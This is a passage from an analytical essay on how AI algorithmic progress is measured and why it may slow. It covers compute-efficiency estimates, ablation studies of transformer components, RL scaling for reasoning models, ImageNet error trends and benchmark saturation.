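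Measured efficiency gains also depend on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because early models can reach it with a little more compute. Better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress when the target is hard. Hernandez and Brown found a similar doubling time, 17 months, for a harder ImageNet target, but in translation a transformer matched a network from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

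The method can't measure AlexNet's own contribution, because no earlier system had reached its accuracy. Hernandez and Brown therefore think they underestimated progress. A commenter on *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* raised the concern that the method may instead overestimate it, because efficiency may improve faster on solved tasks, where others can work back from a known solution, than on unsolved ones.

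Averaging over many tasks also makes progress look smoother. Hernandez and Brown describe commercial optimisation software whose speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. They attribute part of this regularity to the benchmark, which combined 1,892 problems of varying difficulty.

### Language models, 2012 to 2023

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted an equation to 231 models tested on two kinds of text, Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank collection. They started from a scaling law:

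L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, and E the loss that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with the publication date, so a newer model could perform better at the same actual size. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is the eight-month figure that Forethought used in its estimate of r.

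This method assumes that efficiency grows exponentially. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time, and these predicted the performance of held-out models almost as well. The data therefore can't be used to distinguish a steady stream of improvements from a change in how much models gain from scale. When they allowed the rate of progress to change once, they found a pronounced speed-up only if the change came at the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced.

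The 22,000-fold gain comes from extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023, when physical compute grew about a millionfold. No comparison within the dataset showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer contributed a factor of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 46), or nearly two years of progress. That leaves a factor of about 3,000 for everything else. But in their equation, transformers reduce loss by the same percentage at every scale, so the estimated gain rose only from 6.6 at 10^22 operations to 7.2 at 10^25.

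### From 6 to 60 times a year

More recent estimates use benchmarks such as mathematics and programming tests instead of text prediction, so they also include some of the gains from post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the ECI to give each model a capability score S. They then assumed that

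S = k ln F + b

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Models trained with the same recipe have the same b, so the differences between them reveal k. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

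The answer depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families imply efficiency gains of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. The researchers could not explain the difference and were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure. Their full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. When they tracked the models that used the best methods instead of those with the highest scores, the central estimate rose to 9.

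*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, gives a higher estimate for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, the researcher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average weighted by the researcher's own judgement.

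| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | |
| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Benchmark scores, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Benchmark scores, models with the best methods | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | |

Catch-up progress measures how little compute developers need to match a score that somebody has already reached. It can be much faster than progress at the frontier, partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by a co-author of both Ho papers, cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but used only 3% of the teacher's training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to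 train the teacher, so Ho and Denain's team excluded distilled models.

The essay finds weaknesses in every approach. Fitting a line through a handful of models can give absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold efficiency gain in a year. Fitted equations like the one from 2024 assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. Developers may also tune models to the benchmarks. The essay's best guess is 10-fold a year, including all post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. For catch-up progress, the MIRI researcher expected 20-fold over the following year, with a similar interval from 2 to 200.

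### Putting the old parts back

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual discoveries behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablation experiments, replacing one part of a small modern transformer with an older alternative and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
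|---|---|---|
| Normalise signals before each block | Normalise after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMS normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Older schedule | under 1.05 |

None of these four refinements, all made since 2017, doubled efficiency on its own. Multiplying their gains from separate ablations predicts a 3.55-fold advantage over an early transformer, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 1.33-fold. They suspect that multiplying overestimates the total because old components perform worse in a modern design than in the one they came from.

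They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a running memory forward. At this small scale, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, below the predicted 21.7. The total rose to about 76 with generous estimates from other studies added for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. This is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

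### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to discoveries that are worth more at larger scales. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−0.06) with an old design and as C^(−0.09) with a new one, where C is compute, and that the two designs are equally good at C = 1. With 100 units of compute, the new design reaches a loss that the old one needs 100^(0.09/0.06) = 1,000 units to match, so the gain is tenfold. With 10,000 units, the gain is 100-fold.

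Now suppose researchers invent the new design in year 0, and developers then increase compute tenfold every two years.

| Year | Compute | Efficiency gain over the old design | New discoveries since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Measured efficiency grows by 78% a year for twelve years, even though nobody discovers anything after the start. A laboratory whose compute stays at one unit gains no efficiency in that time.

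To see whether this had happened with real models, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters. The avoidable loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 at an easier target to 29 at a harder one. An early-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed it.

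They identify one other discovery whose value grows with scale. In 2020, OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. For 100 times the compute, the rule called for a model about 29 times larger but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and training text should grow about equally, each roughly tenfold in this case. The older rule was only slightly inefficient at the scales OpenAI had tested, but it became more inefficient as models grew.

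Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the gains over an LSTM are as follows.

| Source | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two discoveries account for 88% of the total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

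The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. It extends results from small experiments to budgets many thousands of times larger, and the Epoch essay calls it heroic. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to about 35,900, even when the curve must match the loss measured at 10^16 operations. Without that constraint, the totals run from 17 to 2.16 million. The two large discoveries still supplied most of the gain in every case Gundlach and colleagues tested. They acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned transformers. The figure for rebalancing comes from published formulas, and it is unclear how closely developers followed the older rule.

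### Which baseline?

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, all built the same way but trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate under that comparison is zero.

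The number of breakthroughs counted can depend on compute. If a breakthrough requires a tenfold efficiency gain, the modern transformer qualifies at the harder target, where its gain is 29-fold, but not at the easier one, where it is 7.9-fold. Researchers who tested the design only on small models could reasonably have dismissed it. The dependence on compute also helps explain why estimates of the transformer's gain range from 7-fold to more than 300-fold.

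A smooth exponential in measured efficiency therefore fits all three models of discovery. The number of discoveries could be growing linearly, with each one multiplying efficiency by a similar factor. It could be growing exponentially while the average gain shrinks. Or the discovery rate could have fallen steeply since 2017 while growing compute kept raising the value of a few old ideas. The forecasts differ if compute stops growing. In the example above, the gain would stay at 1,000 until someone made another discovery, whereas a field with a steady flow of discoveries that work at any scale would keep improving. The Epoch essay adds that estimates of r are too high if they include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from researchers, though the newer, faster rates of progress push those estimates up.

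A 2026 forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and the rebalancing, have probably raised efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. The post relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues' results, so it adds little independent support. It contrasts its estimate with one of about fourfold a year, made in 2025 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei described frequent gains of around 1.2x, occasional gains of 2x and rare gains of 10x, a pattern that resembles the heavy-tailed search models.

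He has seen far more unpublished work than outside researchers have, but according to the post, he may count some gains twice. If a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity that it can use drops from 60% to 40%, engineers who restore it to 60% make training 1.5 times as efficient. Someone who counts this as algorithmic progress and also counts all the new chips as extra compute counts the same gain twice. The engineers' work was necessary, but it only let the company use its new hardware as efficiently as it had used the old.

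### How much compute the discoveries needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute researchers used to develop each one. The number of innovations is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' results if most of the 36 brought small gains. The catalogue includes only ideas that developers adopted, so it doesn't show how many failed attempts each success required.

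Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required for development doubled every year, while Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of about 4.1-fold a year in the training compute of notable models. The experiments behind new methods therefore used more compute over time, but less relative to the compute budgets of the leading laboratories.

Barnett also estimated that half of the innovations would have been possible under strict compute limits, such as no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, required, or no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. He concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues are more pessimistic, because an idea that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test. The two conclusions are partly compatible, because half of the innovations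 could account for much less than half of the total gain, and a design invented with little compute may still need a lot of it to show its value.

### Data and post-training

Better data may explain much of the efficiency gain that has been credited to algorithms. Ho and colleagues' 2024 equation can't be used to tell whether a model learned more from the same text or learned from better text. The Epoch essay compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At a gain of 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. The essay cites an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge and attributes most of the improvement to data. Developers now filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models and pay experts to write more.

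The forum post gives an example with known costs. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy spent $73, about 600 times less, training a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. The post roughly divides this reduction into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from code that makes better use of the chips, and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses, but they show how costs could halve every nine months while learning methods improve only fivefold in seven years.

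Post-training is even harder to measure, because companies publish little about the compute it uses. The Epoch essay lists estimated gains of 5- to 30-fold for individual post-training methods and about 10-fold for early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. Reasoning models also use much more compute to answer each question, which a comparison of training compute leaves out. Gundlach and colleagues' study stops in 2023, before these models appeared, so their list could be missing a third large discovery.

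The essay also notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. Discoveries that become more valuable with scale can't explain that, but better data could. Some of the improvement in data comes from new techniques, such as better ways to filter or generate text, but some comes from paying more experts to write examples, which doesn't require a new discovery.

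## Why the first years of a new paradigm look exponential

In the first years of a paradigm, research effort, compute and the number of discoveries usually all grow quickly, so almost any measure of progress can look exponential. The simplest model of growth that starts this way and later slows down is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of discoveries so far, K is the ceiling, and g is the percentage growth rate while N is still tiny. Without the bracket, the equation gives the exponential growth that comes from discoveries speeding up further discoveries. The bracket is the share of the paradigm's discoveries that researchers haven't made yet. When they have made 10% of them, N's percentage growth rate is still 90% of g. When they have made half, it is 50% of g.

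In the table, each field starts with one discovery, and g is set so that the number doubles every year at first.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After four years, the discovery counts are 16, 16 and 14, too close to tell the three fields apart. A ceiling ten times higher delays the slowdown by only 3.3 years, the time tenfold growth takes at the initial rate. The yearly number of new discoveries peaks when the total reaches half the ceiling, and by then the percentage growth rate has fallen to half its initial value.

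The same curve can appear without any discoveries at all. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes how a language model's score R on reasoning problems rises with C, the compute for reinforcement learning (RL):

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. If compute grows at a constant rate h, then C = C₀e^(ht), and the gain over the starting score follows the logistic equation exactly, with g = Bh. One unchanged training method can therefore produce the whole S-curve. If compute stops growing, h and g are both zero.

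Early measurements reveal little about the ceiling, A. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted training runs with both this curve and a line that rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. Both explained over 99% of the variation on average. The plateau typically appears only with far more compute than most RL experiments use. Extrapolations up to about twice the compute used for fitting were reliable in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning.

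### New researchers and old problems

A successful new approach attracts researchers. ImageNet was an annual contest from 2010 to 2017 in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), lists 11 teams in 2010, 4 in 2011 and 6 in 2012. After AlexNet won in 2012, 24 teams entered in 2013 and 36 in 2014, and by then almost all used convolutional networks.

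The number of teams working on deep networks went from one to most of the 24 teams in a single year. A jump like this could happen only once, because after nearly every team had switched, the number could grow only as fast as the field. The newcomers also caught up quickly. In 2013, half of the 18 teams in the classification task had a lower error rate than AlexNet had a year earlier.

One cause is growth in the number of teams. Even if each team had made discoveries at the same constant rate, and discoveries had been just as hard to make as before, the total would still have risen sharply in 2013.

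Newcomers often begin with old problems that the new tool has just made solvable. Suppose there are 1,000 such problems and the number of teams doubles every year. Each team solves about 1% of the remaining problems a year, choosing them independently of the other teams.

| Year | Teams | Problems solved | Solved per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 49 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 91 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 20 | 156 | 7.8 |
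| 4 | 40 | 232 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 80 | 260 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 160 | 169 | 1.1 |

The yearly total of discoveries nearly doubles at first, but the number per team falls from the beginning. Someone who counted discoveries per unit of effort would see diminishing returns two or three years before the total stopped growing.

Deep learning had such a backlog in computer vision. The ImageNet contest also had a localisation task, in which programs had to name an object and show where it was. The best error rate fell from 42.5% in 2011 to 34.2% in 2012, when AlexNet's team won with only a simple method for predicting position. In a harder task, finding every object from 200 categories, average precision almost doubled between 2013 and 2014. The organisers also added about 60,000 fully labelled training images that year, so new data may explain part of the improvement.

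Mathematics may have gone through something similar in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls that OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year. Then a better model arrived, and solutions to problems that staff had long thought about appeared one after another in a single chat thread. Some of these problems had been open for decades, so the burst reflects the backlog of unsolved problems as well as the model's ability.

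Solving old problems is real discovery, unlike hiring more people to look for solutions. But there are a limited number of old problems, and how fast a new tool solves them doesn't indicate how quickly researchers will find new ones it can solve.

### Cheap compute and quick experiments

New methods often start with very little compute, so the first increases are cheap. For example, RL for reasoning comes after pretraining, which is already expensive. In the table, the cost of pretraining is 1 and RL compute increases tenfold at each step.

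| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

If performance rises with the logarithm of RL compute, each tenfold increase in that compute brings the same gain. When RL starts at 1% of the cost of pre-training, the first tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training cost, while the third multiplies the total by 5.5. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord uses the first increase to illustrate what OpenAI may have paid to get from o1, its first reasoning model, to o3. OpenAI has not published the actual costs.

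The early gains therefore depend on increasing inputs and do not require a better method. A laboratory that increases its inputs tenfold three times gets three equal gains, but each costs much more than the last.

Small experiments also let researchers test more ideas. The RL stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took only 90 steps, each with 8 attempts at 64 problems. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that this stage used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used for pretraining. At the chip utilisation it assumes, one Nvidia H100 could run the stage in about a day and a half. The RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours, enough for thousands of runs the size of Phi-4-reasoning's.

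The number of discoveries per dollar can change as experiments become more expensive. If the cost of an informative experiment rises tenfold in a year and the budget rises fourfold, researchers can run only 40% as many experiments as before. They may still make progress if they learn more from each experiment, but they have fewer chances to try unlikely ideas.

Phi-4's low cost is also partly misleading. Microsoft first trained the model on worked solutions from o3-mini, so OpenAI had already paid for much of the search. The figure also excludes the cost of any experiments before the final run.

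### Choosing the winners afterwards

Selection would make paradigms appear to start fast even if new approaches did not progress faster at first. Suppose every approach gains either 10 or 30 units each year, with equal probability, regardless of its age or past gains. If historians use the name "paradigm" only for approaches that gained 30 units in each of their first two years, a quarter of approaches qualify. These approaches gain 30 units a year for the first two years and an average of 20 a year after that, so their progress appears to slow by a third.

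How quickly neural networks seem to have progressed depends on the starting date. Researchers had worked on convolutional networks since the 1980s, but their three best-known advocates, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" them before the 2012 contest. A history that starts in 2012 shows rapid growth from the first year, while one that starts in the 1980s begins with a long, slow period during which many people could reasonably have concluded that the approach had failed.

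The choice of tests can have a similar effect, because most benchmarks cover mathematics and programming, where RL works best. In its comparison of growth curves, Epoch AI cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to verify than the overall figures suggest.

Selection affects only the measurement of progress, and it can't explain all of the rapid early gains. AlexNet beat the runner-up by almost 10 percentage points on the same test images. But selection does distort any attempt to use AlexNet to predict how the next new approach will progress, because the approaches that started slowly are missing from the comparison.

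### ImageNet from 2010 to 2017

The ImageNet contest has the clearest early record of deep learning, because all teams worked on the same task under the same rules. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's five guesses. The organisers' account gives the winning error rates up to 2014, and for that year it compares only entries trained solely on the supplied data. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning rates for 2015 and 2017.

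| Year | Winner | Error | Points gained | Previous error divided by new | Pictures per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | | 3.5 |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 1.09 | 3.9 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 1.57 | 6.1 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 1.40 | 8.5 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 1.75 | 15 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 1.88 | 28 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 1.19 | 33 |
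| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.7 | 1.33 | 44 |

AlexNet's error is often given as 15.3%, but that version used extra training data.

The older methods had almost stopped improving. The best entry without a deep network in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Deep learning made its largest gain in percentage points immediately, and each later gain was smaller than the one before, except in 2014 and 2017, when the gains grew slightly. Someone who looked only at accuracy could have concluded in 2013 that the breakthrough was already wearing off.

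The ratios show the opposite. From 2012 to 2015, the error fell by a factor of 1.66 a year on average, and the factor grew every year. The number of pictures per error rose more than fourfold over those three years, which looks like exponential growth, or slightly faster. From 2015 to 2017, the yearly factor fell to an average of 1.26. Both descriptions are correct, and both eventually show a slowdown, but the dates they give for it are three years apart.

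A single logistic curve describes the accuracy series poorly. If accuracy followed one with a ceiling of 100%, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer would rise by the same amount every year. It rose by 0.39 in 2013, 0.61 in 2014 and 0.66 in 2015, and then by only 0.24 a year. AlexNet also started at 84% of the ceiling, and a logistic curve stops looking exponential well below that level. The early growth is visible only on a scale that stretches the last few percentage points.

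Whether progress slowed after 2015 depends on the lowest achievable error. Some photographs contain several objects but have only one official label, so a sensible answer can count as wrong. Suppose that, for reasons like this, no program could get below 1.8% error. The avoidable error would then have fallen from 14.6% in 2012 to 1.77% in 2015 and 0.45% in 2017, roughly halving each year with no slowdown after 2015. The true minimum is uncertain, and the example shows only how much the conclusion depends on the assumed minimum once error rates are close to it. For comparison, a trained person made errors on about 5% of the pictures.

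At least some of the early progress came from discoveries. More data can't explain the classification gains in the table, because all the teams had the same training pictures. More teams and larger networks probably explain some of the gains. But Hernandez and Brown found that GoogLeNet could match AlexNet with less than a quarter of the compute, so the methods had also improved a lot within two years.

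### Reasoning models from 2024 to 2026

The next case, OpenAI's o1, is much harder to measure. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large gains over GPT-4o to a major algorithmic innovation rather than to much more training compute. That makes o1 a breakthrough in the strict sense on tests of science and mathematics.

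The new model was expensive to use, though. Ord calculates that most of its improvement over an ordinary model came from letting it reason for longer, about 30 times longer in his example. RL made the longer reasoning useful, but users had to pay for it with every question. An account of progress that includes only training compute therefore understates the cost of the first gains.

OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and released o3 four months after o1. At that pace, RL compute would grow a thousandfold in a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called this a "crossover point", because spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on RL was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* concluded that much better results would follow soon, as laboratories raised their RL budgets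 by a few more orders of magnitude.

RL compute could grow quickly from its low base only until it caught up with the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1, used about 6 × 10^23 operations, when the largest training runs used more than 10^26. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would close this gap of roughly 170-fold in nine months. Epoch AI therefore expected RL compute growth to slow within about a year to the rate for training as a whole, which was fourfold per year, and thought that progress might slow too. It added that suitable training problems could also run short.

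Ord was more pessimistic in October 2025. He estimated that RL compute had grown about a millionfold, while total training compute had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by almost a million, which will not be possible for the foreseeable future. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase. In early 2026, the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* similarly predicted that RL could keep its pace for "probably not much more than another year".

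The forecasts about inputs were broadly right. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL had used about as much compute as its pretraining. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the programming-tools company Cursor, reports that Cursor scaled RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model and that post-training used more compute than pretraining had. If nearly all of the post-training compute was RL, the increase roughly doubled the model's total training compute, and another 20-fold increase would multiply it by more than ten. In May, *Composer 2.5* instead announced a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times the total compute.

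Capabilities didn't slow down on that schedule. The record on the ECI kept rising by 14 points a year, while Epoch AI estimates the pace for models without reasoning at 6 points a year. If the index had depended only on the logarithm of RL compute, its growth would have fallen by four-fifths when the growth of RL compute fell from a thousandfold to fourfold a year. Even a much smaller drop should have been visible by late 2026.

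One explanation is that RL itself improved. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts much of his reasoning but argues that the data are limited, since OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and few points remain to show the slope. It also cites small-scale experiments in which one RL method gained more than twice as much as another from the same proportional increase in compute. Laboratories had little reason to look for such improvements while RL still cost little. Since then, they have put much of their effort into applying RL to new domains, which has given them new problems to solve.

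Another explanation is that models learned to make better use of additional reasoning. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, notes that some recent models keep improving when they use more compute on a task than they ever did during training. He thinks laboratories are still learning how to produce this ability. If so, the reasoning paradigm was still early on one of its curves when the easy growth on another had ended.

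Pretraining is a third source of progress, separate from reasoning. OpenAI's November figures give the log-perplexity of its pretrained models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On the company's own code, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and then below 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards.

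OpenAI attributes this acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to automation. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer that the run for GPT-6 Astra was the company's first on more than 100,000 processors. The curve may be less dramatic than it looks, because there is little test data and Ord suspects a measurement artefact. If the curve is roughly right, the straight line on the ECI covers two periods, one driven mainly by reasoning and one in which pretraining also contributed, so it can't show whether reasoning on its own has started to level off.

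The start of the acceleration is also less clear than the release date of o1-preview suggests. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the index, and they meet five months before that release. But connected lines can't include a sudden jump. If o1-preview brought a jump of three points as well as a faster pace, the fitted lines would meet about five months too early, so the acceleration could still have begun with o1-preview.

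Different companies may also have entered the reasoning phase at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and that the frontier as a whole never became four times as fast. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be the same effect of large-scale RL a year later, and not mainly a result of using AI in research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but this doesn't settle the question, because RL compute that starts at 1% of training compute can grow a hundredfold and only double the total.

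A temporary burst of faster growth can leave a lasting gain. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* considers a scenario in which time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then return to doubling every seven months, as before. At the end of the burst, they are about ten times as long as they would have been without it. AI systems remain about two years ahead of the old trend even after growth slows.

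## How returns diminish as a paradigm matures

After the early surge of researchers, cheap compute and newly solvable problems, progress within a paradigm can slow for four reasons. Researchers use the best ideas first, so the remaining ones bring smaller gains. Methods overlap, so a new one improves a good system less than it would have improved a crude one. Testing ideas on the largest models gets more expensive, so the same budget pays for fewer tests. Researchers also converge on one approach, so fewer of them explore alternatives. Benchmark scores can also flatten because they are near the maximum, even when research has not slowed.

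| Cause | What gets worse | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Best ideas used first | Size of the remaining ideas | A new paradigm |
| Overlapping gains | What an idea adds to the current system | A system with different weaknesses |
| Costlier tests | Number of ideas tested per dollar | Small tests that predict large-scale results |
| Converging attention | Range of ideas that researchers try | More people on other approaches |
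| Saturated benchmark | Only the measurement | A harder test |

Overlap between methods is easy to mistake for a shortage of ideas. Suppose a training run takes 60 minutes, including 24 spent moving data between chips, and two methods each halve that data-moving time. Either one alone cuts the run to 48 minutes, a 1.25-fold gain. Together they can at best cut the 24 minutes to 6, a 1.43-fold gain rather than the 1.56-fold predicted by multiplying their separate gains. If both remove the same data transfers, the second method adds nothing. Such overlap could explain why the four refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gained much less together than their separate results predicted.

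Testing gets harder as gains shrink, even on a model of fixed size. Two runs of the same code give slightly different results, and the number of runs needed to confirm a gain is inversely proportional to the square of the gain's size. A gain a tenth as large takes about 100 times as many runs to confirm.

Convergence on one approach wastes effort if good ideas remain to be found in others. In a blind search, 1,000 attempts on one approach yield about 7.5 records, whereas 100 attempts on each of ten approaches yield about 52 in total. But a record in a weak approach may be worth little, so concentrating on the strongest one can still be sensible.

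### When a test runs out of points

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that research returns are diminishing and that an intelligence explosion is therefore unlikely. He cites scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark for language models that covers 57 subjects. According to his chart, yearly spending on AI research and development grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025.

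MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the annual gains had to shrink regardless of research progress. At 16.1 points a year, even a model that started at zero would answer every question correctly in just over six years. Questions with wrong official answers lower the practical maximum below 100%.

The same advance also adds fewer points near the top of the scale. Going from 44% to 60% accuracy raises a model's odds of a correct answer 1.9-fold, and so does going from 92% to 95.6%, but the first gain is 16 points and the second is 3.6. The fall in El Louadi's chart is therefore compatible with steady progress but doesn't prove it.

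Scores still rose sharply during this period on tests with more room for improvement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the best score on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. On the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, which asks models to reproduce published results, no model scored above 21% in 2024, but one from late 2025 reached 78%.

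El Louadi's spending figures are also a rough measure of research effort. They come from firms that track investment, and they cover the whole industry rather than just the work that improved MMLU scores. If spending rose nearly fivefold while capability grew at a constant pace, returns to research would still have diminished, but showing this requires a measure of capability on which scores aren't approaching the maximum.

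His second chart shows the loss of AI models falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no sign of self-improvement. But he calculated the line by applying a scaling law to the growth of training compute, so it would be smooth even if models had begun to improve themselves.

People who switch to a new test whenever scores on the old one approach the maximum can also miss a slowdown, because they will keep seeing large gains in points. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that critics were already announcing diminishing returns in deep learning in 2022, and that models have so far passed every predicted plateau. They add that a plateau could still come.

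### The NanoGPT speedrun

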